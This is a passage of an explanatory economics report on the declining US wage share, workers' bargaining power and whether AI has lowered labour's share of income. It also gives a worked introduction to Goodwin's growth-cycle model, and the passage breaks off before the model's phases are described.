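# The Wage Share and Human Bargaining Power in a Heavily Automated Economy

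## What the wage share measures and why it may matter for human influence

The wage share, also called the labour share, is the fraction of an economy's output that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. Economists have studied this split for two centuries, mostly to understand how income is distributed. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have given it another use, as a rough gauge of how much an economy still needs people. If firms and states come to need fewer people's work, what happens to people's pay and to their influence over how firms and states behave?

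The worry is that people's influence is tied to their pay. Workers who are hard to replace can hold out for higher wages, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to listen to them. Whether the wage share tracks either kind of influence is less clear, and depends partly on what the measure includes.

### The wage share and the wage level

Suppose a bakery with five employees sells bread for 500,000 dollars in a year and spends 200,000 on flour, electricity and other things from other firms. Its value added is the remaining 300,000, the part of the output that the bakery contributed. Without this subtraction, adding up the sales of all firms would count the flour twice, once at the mill and once in the loaf. The owner pays the employees 180,000 in wages and benefits. The other 120,000 covers wear on the ovens, interest to the bank and the owner's profit. The wage share is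 the part of value added that goes to employees, here 180,000 divided by 300,000, or 60%.

Now the owner installs better ovens and an automated ordering system. Value added rises to 400,000 and total pay to 200,000. Average pay per employee rises 11%, from 36,000 to 40,000, but the wage share falls to 50%.

The wage share and the wage level, which is what a worker earns per hour or per year, can move in opposite directions. The share equals average pay divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever output per worker grows faster than pay. At the bakery, the new ovens raised average pay from 36,000 to 40,000 and output per worker from 60,000 to 80,000, so the wage share fell from 60% to 50%. The United States is in a similar position. Real hourly pay in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.0% higher than a year earlier, while the labour share was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in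 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The same accounting works for a whole country. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, describes an economy that produces 100 dollars of output. Corporations pay 60 dollars to workers and keep 40 as profits, of which 20 go to households as dividends and 20 buy new capital goods. The split of income affects the number of jobs because these goods are used in the next year's production and, so far, have needed workers to operate them. If workers win a larger share, firms have less profit left to invest, and hiring may slow.

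The wage share is an incomplete measure of how ordinary people are doing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* points out that a chief executive's salary counts as labour income, just as a cleaner's does. The share can therefore hold steady while pay shifts towards a few people at the top. Some workers are also owners who collect dividends and interest, and Karabarbounis warns that the share may be a poor proxy for inequality for that reason. But this overlap is small in the United States, where the bottom half of households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US central bank. A household in the bottom half has very little capital income to fall back on if its pay stops.

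### Bargaining power and outside options

The bakers' share of the bakery's value added depends partly on bargaining power, which is workers' ability to win better terms. That ability depends on what each side loses if they fail to agree. What a worker or a firm gets without an agreement is called their outside option.

Suppose a bakery would lose 42,000 dollars of value added a year if one baker left. The baker's outside option, a mix of unemployment benefit and the prospect of another job, is worth 30,000. Any wage between 30,000 and 42,000 leaves both the baker and the bakery better off than parting. If they split the difference evenly, as simple bargaining models assume, the baker earns 36,000.

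Suppose a rival bakery offers the baker 36,000. The range of wages that both sides would accept narrows to between 36,000 and 42,000, and an even split now gives 39,000. Suppose instead that there is no rival, but a machine comes on the market that does the baker's work for 34,000 a year. The owner will not pay the baker more than that, so the range runs from 30,000 to 34,000. The baker settles for 32,000, even though the owner has not bought the machine and nobody has lost a job. The job disappears only if the machine's price falls below 30,000, because the owner will then pay less than the baker would accept.

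Across a whole economy, the baker's outside option depends heavily on the employment rate, the fraction of the labour force that has a job. The labour force is everyone who works or is looking for work. If 95 out of 100 people in it have jobs, the employment rate is 95%, and a baker who quits will probably find something soon. But the rate can barely change when automation eliminates jobs, because people who give up looking for work leave the labour force. If five of those 95 lose their jobs and stop looking, the rate falls only to 90 out of 95, or 94.7%.

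Recessions give some evidence that this works outside textbooks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the labour share fell by about 1.3 percentage points, on average, in the three quarters after the low point of six US recessions. Its explanation is that workers are less likely to demand higher wages when many people are looking for work, and that employers hesitate to raise wages while they are unsure of the recovery. Output therefore recovers faster than pay. Six recessions are a small sample, however, and the brief recession of 1980 was an exception. Glombowski and Krüger also caution that no automatic mechanism makes real wages rise whenever the employment rate does. Law, unions and custom all influence whether they rise.

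### Marx's reserve army

The idea that the unemployed hold down the wages of the employed is much older than modern bargaining theory. In *Capital* (1867), Marx called the unemployed and half-employed an "industrial reserve army" and argued that its growth and shrinkage regulate the general movement of wages.

Marx described a loop between wages and investment. Owners turn part of their profits into new capital, which needs workers. If this goes on long enough, the demand for workers exceeds the supply and wages rise. Higher wages reduce profits, and investment slows "because the stimulus of gain is blunted". Demand for workers then weakens, and wages fall back to a level at which capital can grow again. Marx also allowed that wages could keep rising if the rise did not interfere with investment. A century later, the economist Richard Goodwin modelled the loop with a pair of equations in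 which the wage share and the employment rate drive each other in cycles.

*Capital* also describes a second limit on wages, which can take effect before investment slows. Between 1849 and 1859, railways, factories, mines and war drew labourers away from English farms, and weekly farm wages in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings. Economists of the time expected higher wages to lead to larger families and eventually to more labourers. Farmers could not wait a generation for this, so they brought in machinery, and "in a moment the labourers were redundant again", Marx writes. This is an anecdote, with no count of the machines or the labourers, but simple arithmetic supports the general point. If owners at first spend half of their capital on wages and later, with more machinery, only an eighth, total capital has to quadruple to keep the wage bill the same.

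### How easily machines replace people

The farmers' trick worked because the machines did much the same job as the labourers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. An elasticity of one means that when machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use 1% more capital per worker.

Say that workers start with 60% of output, and that the cost of using machines then halves relative to wages.

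- With an elasticity of 1.5, firms move to about 2.8 times as much capital per worker. They buy so many machines that total spending on machines rises relative to spending on wages, even though each machine is cheaper. The wage share falls to about 51%. A call centre where software can answer most of the calls would be like this.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, capital per worker rises only about 1.4 times, since extra machines are of little use without people to run them. The wage share rises to about 68%. A bakery in which every oven needs a baker is closer to this case.

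At exactly one, the two effects cancel and the share stays at 60%. In general, when machines become *R* times cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of wages to capital income changes by a factor of *R* to the power of (1 − *e*), where *e* is the elasticity. (This assumes that the elasticity stays constant and that firms pay labour and capital what each adds to output.)

The history of the wage share is consistent with more than one value of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes two accounts of the decline in recent decades. In the first, by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, cheaper capital goods, especially computers, led firms in more than 50 countries to use more capital and relatively less labour, which explains about half of the fall. This requires an elasticity above one. Robert Lawrence argues instead that capital and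 labour are complements, with an elasticity below one. In his account, technology raised workers' productivity so quickly that labour, measured by what it can produce, became more plentiful relative to capital. Labour's share then fell because, when the two are hard to substitute, the one that becomes more plentiful receives a smaller share of income.

Both accounts lead to a lower wage share, but they imply opposite forecasts for AI. Cheap, abundant AI capital lowers the share further if the elasticity is above one, but should raise it if the elasticity is below one, at least while AI systems still need people to work with them. An estimate from the age of the desktop computer might not settle which forecast applies, because the elasticity depends on what machines can do, and AI changes that.

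### Three sources of leverage

Workers have leverage mainly because they can refuse to work or quit for another job, and because states need them as taxpayers and voters.

A strike puts pressure on an employer by causing losses. In the bakery's first set of accounts, a strike that closes the bakery for a week costs the owner about 2,300 dollars (a week's share of the 120,000) and the employees about 3,500 in lost pay. If machines could produce 40% of the usual value added with no one on shift, the owner, with no wages to pay that week, would lose nothing, ignoring the cost of the machines and any loss of customer goodwill. So a strike can stop putting pressure on the owner long before machines can do all of the strikers' work.

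Workers can quit without a union or any coordination, but they need another employer to go to. Bakers can move if AI systems take over their work in one town, but if AI systems can do most kinds of work everywhere, everyone's outside options shrink at the same time. People also use their choice of job to influence the economy, for example by avoiding industries they think are harmful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that such an industry could hire competent AI workers instead.

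The third source is the state's reliance on its citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this reliance pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. Their counterexample is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue and has less need to care what its citizens think. The law gives people a vote whether or not they have a job. Kulveit and colleagues class voting, along with consumer choice, as explicit influence, and contrast it with the implicit influence people have because a system cannot run without them. They suspect that implicit influence may matter more, and that nobody notices this because nobody has seen a society without it.

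Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. In the milder, relative form, people stay well off and may even become better off than before, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by aggregate measures.

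The bakers whose pay rose by 11% while their share fell by ten points may illustrate the relative form, but they could equally just have good jobs and better equipment. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparison, and do not estimate how much influence people lose with each point of wage share. They also describe the US share as stable at around 60% for over a century, whereas Karabarbounis measures a fall of roughly 5 percentage points between 1929 and 2022. This fall does not refute their argument, which is about a future in which the share heads towards zero, but it means that some decline has already happened and that researchers can study any political effects it had.

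### The order of the assessment

Drawing a conclusion about human influence from the wage share takes several steps, starting with measurement. National accounts can show whether and when the wage share has fallen, but they cannot by themselves show that AI caused the fall, because trade, market power and accounting conventions also affect the share.

Goodwin's model ties the wage share to jobs and investment. Its equations show what has to be true for scarce labour to raise wages and for high wages to reduce employment, but data are needed to tell whether real economies meet those conditions. Employment and the wage share do tend to move in a loop, one following the other, but that pattern alone doesn't confirm Goodwin's explanation. *Pseudo-Goodwin cycles in a Minsky model* produces a similar loop from a model in which debt, not a squeeze on profits, drives the booms and busts. Evidence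 on bargaining addresses the mechanism more directly, because it bears on whether people who fear for their jobs settle for less, but that fear is hard to separate from everything else that has weakened workers over the same decades.

When the model includes automation, its predictions for the wage share depend on how much of the work machines can do and how much of their profits owners reinvest. Whether full automation drives the share to zero in the long run depends on the elasticity of substitution and on whether any work remains that only people can do.

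The argument that people who lose economic leverage also lose political influence rests on historical comparisons between states that depended more and less on their citizens' work and taxes. No state has yet been able to do without its people's work entirely, so any conclusion about one that could is an extrapolation. The distinction between income and influence also matters for policy. Taxes, transfers and shared ownership can replace lost pay, but a government that provides most people's income may also gain power over them.

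## Measuring the wage share and testing whether AI has lowered it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the wage share at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a lower figure, with employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 below half. Both figures are based on official statistics, but they differ by 3.4 points because they divide different kinds of pay by different totals. That gap is about twice the fall in the Bureau's series since early 2024.

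### What goes into the fraction

Employees' pay, which includes wages, bonuses, tips, employers' pension contributions and some stock options, is easy to measure. The labor income of the self-employed is harder to measure because their earnings combine a return on their work with a return on what they own. For example, if a driver makes 60,000 dollars a year from a ride-hailing app after expenses, some of that pays for the driver's time and some for the use of the car, but the tax return does not separate the two.

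Karabarbounis considers it a mistake to count all of this income as capital income. One alternative is to assume that the driver earns the same hourly pay as taxi company drivers. If that pay is 25 dollars an hour and the driver works 2,000 hours, 50,000 dollars is labour income. Another is to assume that the driver's income splits between labour and capital as a taxi company's does. If the company pays 70% of its value added to drivers, 42,000 dollars is labour income. The Bureau uses the first method, while Karabarbounis prefers the second. The choice affects the trend as well as the level. Between 1946 and 2022 the US share fell by about 9 points under the first method and by 6.5 points under the second. Of the six measures in Karabarbounis's review, the one closest to the official series falls the most.

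The denominator leaves even more room. In 2019 American employees received 11.4 trillion dollars, and the national accounts that Karabarbounis sets out allow at least four ways to turn that sum into a share:

| Denominator | Billion dollars | Wage share |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 21,521 | 53.2% |
| GDP minus taxes on production, net of subsidies | 20,041 | 57.1% |
| The same, minus the income of the self-employed | 18,487 | 61.9% |
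| The same, minus depreciation | 15,007 | 76.3% |

Sales taxes and similar levies go to neither workers nor owners, so it makes sense to leave them out when calculating the wage share. Leaving out the income of the self-employed means assuming that it splits between labor and capital in the same proportion as other income.

Depreciation, the wear and obsolescence of capital, is more contentious. Households can't spend the money that goes to replacing a worn-out oven, which is a reason to subtract depreciation from output when measuring living standards. Karabarbounis keeps it in, because replacing capital uses up real resources and because statisticians estimate depreciation rather than observe it. But computers and software lose their value faster than buildings, so as firms buy more of them, depreciation takes up a growing share of gross output. The wage share of gross output then falls,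 even if the split of what remains after depreciation stays the same. Data centres full of short-lived chips would also lower it.

Intellectual property raises a similar problem. Suppose the bakery from the earlier example spent 20,000 of the 200,000 dollars it paid other firms each year on software. If statisticians treat the software as an ordinary expense, like flour, the bakery's value added is 300,000 dollars and its wage share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, because the bakery will use it for years, value added is 320,000 dollars and the wage share is 56%, even though nobody's pay has changed. The US accounts treat such spending as investment. Karabarbounis defends this, though some economists disagree.

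Finally, the Bureau's series covers only businesses outside farming, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It leaves out government and housing, which the 49.6% figure includes. Including housing lowers the share because almost all housing income counts as capital income, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. The 49.6% figure is lower than the Bureau's partly because it counts no labour income for the self-employed.

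### Pay, productivity and prices

Changes in prices also affect the share, so it helps to separate them from changes in output:

wage share = (hourly pay ÷ output per hour) ÷ price of output

The part in brackets is the unit labour cost, which is what firms pay workers per unit of output. The wage share falls whenever this cost grows more slowly than the price of output, which can happen even when pay grows faster than productivity.

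In the year to the third quarter of 2026, for example, hourly pay rose 4.5% and output per hour rose 2.1%, so unit labour cost rose 2.4%. Firms' output prices rose 4.1%. Dividing 1.024 by 1.041 gives 0.984, so the share fell by 1.6% of its earlier level. The same figure appears in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In percentage points, the fall was about 0.9, from about 53.9% to 53.0%.

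The purchasing power of pay depends on consumer prices, which rose by only about 3.5%, so real hourly pay still grew by 1.0%. About two thirds of the year's fall in the wage share came from productivity growing faster than the purchasing power of pay. The other third came from firms' prices growing faster than consumer prices. Only the larger part resembles what people usually mean when they worry about machines replacing workers.

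### The American series since 1947

The Bureau's series stood at 66.2% in the last quarter of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The latest figure is 53.0%, so the share fell about two points in four decades and then about eleven in the next 26 years.

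The Bureau's indexes of unit labour costs and prices imply that the share averaged about 56.5% in 2017 and was 54.7% in early 2024, 54.0% in early 2026 and 53.0% two quarters later. More than half of the fall since early 2024 came in those last six months, when output per hour rose 1.4% and hourly pay 1.7%, so the unit labour cost hardly moved, while output prices rose 2.2%. A burst of automation should make productivity rise much faster than pay. This looks more like a jump in prices and profit margins, although a boom in AI investment could have contributed to it by letting suppliers of scarce chips charge more.

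Even these figures may not last. The share for the second quarter of 2026 has had three values so far:

- On 6 August the Department of Labor (2026), the Bureau's parent department, published 52.9%.
- On 3 September the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered this to 52.8%.
- In November the Bureau took in an annual update of the national accounts, which raised the growth of hourly pay in that quarter from an annual rate of 2.6% to 4.0%. The new indexes imply a share of about 53.4%.

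The share fell by about 0.4 points over the summer in the revised data, but comparing September's 52.8% with November's 53.0% would suggest that it rose. Outdated figures are easy to use by mistake. Barr, the central bank governor, cited 52.8% in a speech on 12 November, a week after the Bureau had replaced it, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

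Some revisions are smaller. The share for the third quarter of 2025 was 53.8% when Fortune (2026) reported it as a record low, and the current data imply 53.9%. But a revision of 0.6 points is two thirds as large as the fall over the past year, so a single quarter's figure provides little evidence about AI. The 53.0% figure is preliminary, and the Bureau is due to publish a revised one on 8 December 2026.

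### Why some economists have called the share stable

For much of the twentieth century, economists treated a constant wage share as a basic fact. Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and Nicholas Kaldor built it into the theory of growth in 1957. A year later, Robert Solow suspected that the stability might be an illusion.

An economist looking at American corporate data in 1995 would have had good reason to call the wage share constant. Karabarbounis estimates that the share fell by only 0.1 percentage points a decade between 1946 and 1995, and then by 3.3 points a decade until 2022.

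The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. If self-employed income is divided between labor and capital in the same proportion as other income, the wage share for the whole economy rose through the 1930s and the Second World War, then fell. In 2022 it was one percentage point lower than in 1929, but nine points lower than in 1946, when it was near its peak. The claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the US share has been stable is therefore close to the truth if measured from 1929, but far from it if measured from 1946.

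The wage share has also fallen in many other countries, at least up to 2019, when Karabarbounis's international data end. It fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including China, India, Germany, Japan and Mexico, but not in Brazil, Russia or the United Kingdom. Across 27 countries with data since 1980, the median fall was 6.7 points. Across 57 countries with data since 1995, it was 2.5 points, and in about a quarter of them the share rose by a point or more.

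### What lowered the share before AI

It is hard to work out the cause of a fall from the wage share alone. In the simplest version of a formula that Karabarbounis uses, with an elasticity of substitution of one,

wage share = (1 − α) ÷ (μ × θ)

Here α is the weight of capital in production, which grows when machines take over tasks. The markup μ is a firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. The last term, θ, measures employers' power over pay. It is the revenue one more worker adds, divided by the wage.

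Suppose that α is 0.4 and that firms have no power over prices or pay, so μ and θ both equal one. The wage share is then 60%. Any of three changes would, on its own, lower it to 54.5%. Firms could gain the power to charge 10% above cost, they could gain enough power over their workers to raise θ by 10%, or machines could take over enough tasks to raise α to 0.455. To tell these cases apart, economists have to look at where and when the share fell, and at what happened to profits, investment and jobs.

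#### Automation and cheaper machines

Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible cause, but concedes that this is not necessarily the dominant view among economists. The best evidence is that the wage share fell so widely. It is unlikely to have fallen for unrelated reasons in countries as different as India and the United States, and computers became cheaper in all of them. Within the United States, the share fell in 16 of 20 industries between the periods 1987–2003 and 2005–2021, including by almost 12 points in manufacturing and 14 in wholesale trade. Nearly all of the national decline came from falls within industries rather than from the growth of industries with low wage shares.

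The usual objection is that cheaper machines lower the wage share only if the elasticity of substitution is above one, and most of the older estimates are below one. Karabarbounis replies that those estimates often come from individual firms or plants, and that a whole economy can replace labour more easily than any firm in it. For example, a town might have a traditional bakery, where every oven needs a baker, and a bread factory that runs without bakers. Neither can replace people with machines. But if the factory's machines improve, its bread gets cheaper, customers switch, and the town's wage share falls. The objection also matters less if machines take over tasks that only people could do before, because that raises α, which lowers the wage share whatever the elasticity.

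Another problem is that automation does not explain all the economic changes of the period. *Back to the Surplus* (Jacobo, 2022) fits a model with both automation and wage bargaining to the US economy. In the model, automation accounts for much of the fall in the wage share after 2000, but not for the rise in profitability since the early 1980s or the fall in unemployment.

#### Market power

If firms face less competition, they can raise prices above cost and keep the difference. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average American markup rose from about 20% to 60% in four decades. Karabarbounis accepts that markups have risen, but finds this increase too large to make economic sense. In the formula above, a rise in μ from 1.2 to 1.6 would, on its own, cut the wage share by a quarter, for instance from 62% to 46.5%. No measure of the US share has fallen that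 far over those decades. Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated a smaller rise in markups of about 6 points worldwide, which would explain the half of the global decline in the wage share that they do not attribute to cheaper capital goods.

Firms with growing market power should hire fewer people and charge more, as Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers pointed out in 2020, according to Jacobo. But unemployment and inflation both fell over the decades in question. The growth of very large firms doesn't settle whether market power lowered the wage share either. The bread factory may dominate its town because it has better machines, and it would then lower the wage share even in a perfectly competitive market.

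#### Weaker workers

Stansbury and Summers attribute the fall in the wage share to workers' loss of bargaining power. Suppose a strong union secures part of a firm's profits for its members. If the union weakens, the firm can keep that part without raising prices or cutting jobs. Profits then rise and the wage share falls, while unemployment and inflation can stay low, and no other explanation fits all four trends as neatly.

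In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labour think tank, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) make a related case. They blame weaker unions, a minimum wage that lost value and long periods of high unemployment. Their most interesting evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity accelerated, yet pay grew well for most workers because unemployment was unusually low. They also argue that much of the evidence that technology is responsible is circular, because economists assume that labour markets are competitive and then infer from a change in wages that technology must have changed the demand for workers. This is a fair criticism of some research on wage inequality, but it applies less well to the wage share, which can fall while typical wages grow.

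The worker-power explanation has some historical support. Some measures of the US wage share rose when the New Deal strengthened workers in the 1930s, and Germany's wage share fell faster during the Hartz reforms of the 2000s, which weakened workers there.

International comparisons, however, weaken this explanation without refuting it. The wage share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where a high and fairly steady proportion of employees kept the right to bargain collectively. It fell in countries where the minimum wage lost ground relative to typical pay, such as France and the United States, but also in Canada, South Korea and Spain, where the minimum wage gained ground. Karabarbounis adds that several recent studies of individual workplaces find that employers' power over pay has declined. But workers with the right to bargain may still lack the power to win, and a union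 whose members fear losing their jobs may ask for little.

Jacobo concludes that both explanations are needed for the United States. In the model, changes in support for workers explain the profit squeeze of the 1960s and the recovery of profits after 1980, and automation explains much of what happened to wages after 2000. Consistent with this, most of the fall in the Bureau's series came after 2000. But the model covers only one country, and the two causes interact, because a firm that has to pay more for labour has more reason to automate.

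#### Trade and measurement

Trade, at least in its textbook form, is a weaker explanation for the fall in the wage share. When a rich country opens up to a poor one, the rich country should specialise in industries that use a lot of capital and see its wage share fall, while the poor country should specialise in industries that use a lot of labour and see its share rise. But the share also fell in China, India and Mexico. Trade may still have contributed in other ways, such as by making imported machines cheaper. Karabarbounis considers its role an open question.

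The choice of measure can change the estimated size of the decline, but probably not its direction. The six measures for the United States have all fallen since 1946, by 4.5 to 9.3 percentage points. Changes in housing, self-employment or accounting are also unlikely to have produced the same error in most of the world's large economies.

### What studies of AI have found so far

Most of the decline happened too early for AI to have caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI systems that could do much office work came later. The US share fell eleven points between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2026, and about nine of those points had been lost by early 2024. Profits follow a similar pattern. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital in American corporations has been unusually high since the pandemic, a step up from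 the years before it.

AI could still have contributed to the last two points. Researchers have looked for its effects mainly in employment data, which they can break down by age and occupation, and the results are mixed.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds that in the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than among their peers. This gap doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19% even though total employment had grown slightly. The study does not find displacement across the whole labour market.

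French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment.

In Canada the pattern is less clear. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a Head Topics report of November 2026. Hiring of young people had fallen there too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy may therefore explain part of the decline in the other two studies, since it usually hits people looking for their first job hardest. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs removes the part of a slowdown that affects both equally, but not the effect of a slump that is worse in exposed industries, such as the one in technology firms after they had hired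 heavily during the pandemic.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), compares white-collar employment with its trend from before the pandemic. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if that trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar hiring would have slowed anyway, for example because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, part of the gap disappears.

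A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia argues that AI could permanently lower the wage share by automating a wave of cognitive tasks, according to Central Banking's *AI threatens labour's share of income, research finds*. The paper expects AI to transform jobs overall, not eliminate them, but holds that this reassurance "misses the point" because labour's share can shrink even if people keep working. The distinction is sound, though the claim about the wage share is a forecast, not a measurement of anything AI has already done.

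In November, Barr judged that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far, according to IANS's *Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was making some workers more productive and creating some new occupations.

Even under assumptions that favor the AI explanation, the 1.5 million missing jobs could account for less than half of the fall in the wage share since early 2024. They equal a little under 1% of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls. Suppose that AI is the reason all of them are missing, that they would have paid one and a half times the average, and that firms produce just as much without them. Total pay would then be about 1.4% lower than otherwise, and the wage share about 0.7 points lower. If the young workers in the Stanford study earn 1% of all pay, losing a fifth of their jobs lowers the share by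 only about 0.1 points.

This arithmetic leaves out people who, like the baker in the earlier example, kept their jobs but settled for less. Job counts would not show this, and if many workers are in the same position, AI could lower the wage share well before it lowers employment.

### Telling an AI effect from the older trend

The wage share was already falling, so a new record low is not evidence that AI has lowered it. Better evidence would be a faster fall than before, occurring where and how we would expect if AI were the cause.

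The baseline is the trend from 1996 to 2022, when Karabarbounis's measure closest to the official series fell by 2.3 points a decade. From early 2024 to early 2026, the Bureau's series fell only slightly faster, at about 3.3 points a decade. Including the next two quarters doubles that rate to 6.6. Almost all the evidence for a break in the trend therefore comes from six months in which prices jumped. If the share stays at 53% or falls further once prices have settled, the evidence will be much stronger. If firms' prices then grow more slowly than their labour costs, the share will recover and the apparent break will disappear.

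The wage share in each industry may be more informative than the national total. Before AI, it fell most in wholesale trade, mining and manufacturing, but by only 3 percentage points in finance and 1 point in the management of companies. AI is best at office work, so if the wage share fell sharply in finance and professional services but changed little in construction or restaurants, the older trend could not easily explain it. The opposite pattern would be evidence against AI as the cause, at least until robots can do more manual work.

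If AI were replacing many workers, firms would also produce more with each remaining hour of work. Output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but almost exactly the average since 1947. Large-scale displacement should eventually push growth well above that average, although firms may need years to reorganise their work around AI.

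Knowing which firms earn the extra profits would also help. Barr described how AI could lower the wage share without replacing anyone, if a few dominant AI companies captured most of the gains while smaller firms struggled to get comparable technology. In that case, profits would rise mainly at the firms that sell AI and the chips it runs on. If AI is replacing workers, wage bills should shrink relative to output at the firms that use it. The two cases call for different remedies, since stronger competition would help with the first but might speed up the replacement of workers in the second.

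Comparing countries could help separate the effect of AI from that of weak bargaining power. If countries adopt AI at a similar pace and the wage share falls as much in Denmark, where unions are strong, as in the United States, technology is the likelier cause. If the share falls only where workers have little protection, the result would support Bivens and Zipperer, who argue that technology hurts workers mainly when employers already have more power than workers. That result would not rule out a role for AI, because employers could still be using it as a threat.

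## The Goodwin model of wages, profits and jobs

The Goodwin model expresses Marx's loop between wages, investment and jobs as two equations. Richard Goodwin, an American economist, presented it in Rome in 1965 and published it in 1967. Its cycles continue without outside shocks. Goodwin (1982), in *A Growth Cycle*, called it "starkly schematised and hence quite unrealistic", but its simplicity lets a reader trace every result to the assumption behind it.

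### The assumptions

The economy makes a single good, which people either consume or use as capital. Output and profits are what remains after firms have replaced worn-out capital, and all amounts are adjusted for inflation. There are six further assumptions:

1. It takes a fixed amount of capital to produce one unit of yearly output. This is the capital–output ratio, σ. If σ is 3, an economy with 3 trillion dollars of capital produces 1 trillion a year.
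2. Output per worker grows at a steady rate α, here 2% a year, whatever happens to wages.
3. The labour force grows at a steady rate β, here 1% a year.
4. Workers spend all their wages.
5. Owners turn a fraction *k* of their profits into new capital and spend the rest.
6. Real wages grow at the rate −γ + ρ*v*, where *v* is the employment rate.

Goodwin set *k* to one, so that owners reinvest all their profits. Theocarakis (2021), in *R.M. Goodwin "A Growth Cycle"*, describes this as a simplification and says any constant proportion would do. Grasselli and Maheshwari (2018), in *Testing a Goodwin model with general capital accumulation rate*, added *k* to the two equations and estimated it from data. They credit the idea to an earlier, more complicated model by Ryzhenkov.

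The sixth assumption is Marx's reserve army in one line. With ρ = 1 and γ = 0.93, real wages stand still when 93% of the labour force has a job, and each further percentage point of employment adds one point to wage growth. At 95% employment, wages grow 2% a year. (Taken literally, the line also implies that wages would fall 93% a year if nobody had a job, but the model only needs it to be roughly right near full employment.)

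### From the assumptions to two equations

Since the wage share, *u*, is the wage divided by output per worker, it grows at the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth:

growth of *u* = (−γ + ρ*v*) − α

The employment rate takes one more step. Profits are a fraction 1 − *u* of output, and owners add *k*(1 − *u*) of output to their capital each year. Since capital is σ times output, it grows at the rate *k*(1 − *u*)/σ, and output grows just as fast. But each worker produces α more every year, so the number of jobs grows more slowly than output, at *k*(1 − *u*)/σ − α. The labour force meanwhile grows at β, which leaves:

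growth of *v* = *k*(1 − *u*)/σ − (α + β)

Multiplying each growth rate by its variable gives the change per year, which mathematicians write with a dot:

u̇ = *u*[ρ*v* − (α + γ)]

v̇ = *v*[*k*(1 − *u*)/σ − (α + β)]

The employment rate alone determines whether the wage share rises or falls, and the wage share alone determines whether the employment rate rises or falls.

### The resting point

Both variables stand still if the two brackets are zero. This happens at

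*v*\* = (α + γ)/ρ

*u*\* = 1 − σ(α + β)/*k*

With the numbers above, *v*\* is 0.95. At 95% employment, wages grow exactly as fast as productivity, so the wage share doesn't change.

The formula for *u*\* is easier to understand in dollars. If the labour force grows 1% a year and output per worker grows 2%, capital has to grow 3% a year to keep the same fraction of people in work. With output of 1 trillion dollars and capital of 3 trillion, that takes 90 billion of new capital a year. Owners who reinvest all their profits need profits of 90 billion, or 9% of output, which leaves 91% for workers. If owners reinvest only a quarter of their profits (*k* = 0.25), profits have to be 360 billion, and the wage share *u*\* is 64%.

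The first of these figures is implausibly high. Mohun and Veneziani (2006), in *Goodwin Cycles and the U.S. Economy, 1948-2004*, put American values into the formula with *k* = 1 and got a wage share of 92.1%, but the actual average in the corporate sector was 78.9%. The simplest fix is to allow a smaller *k*. Even the 64% is a share of output after depreciation, so it isn't directly comparable with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 53.0%.

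The resting point exists only if *k* is larger than σ(α + β), which is 0.09 here. If owners reinvested less than 9% of their profits, capital could not grow 3% a year even if they paid no wages, and the employment rate would fall towards zero.

### Four phases of the cycle

Suppose that *k* = 0.25 and 95% of the labour force has a job, but the wage share is 60%, four points below its resting value. The economy then goes through four phases, each lasting about seven years.

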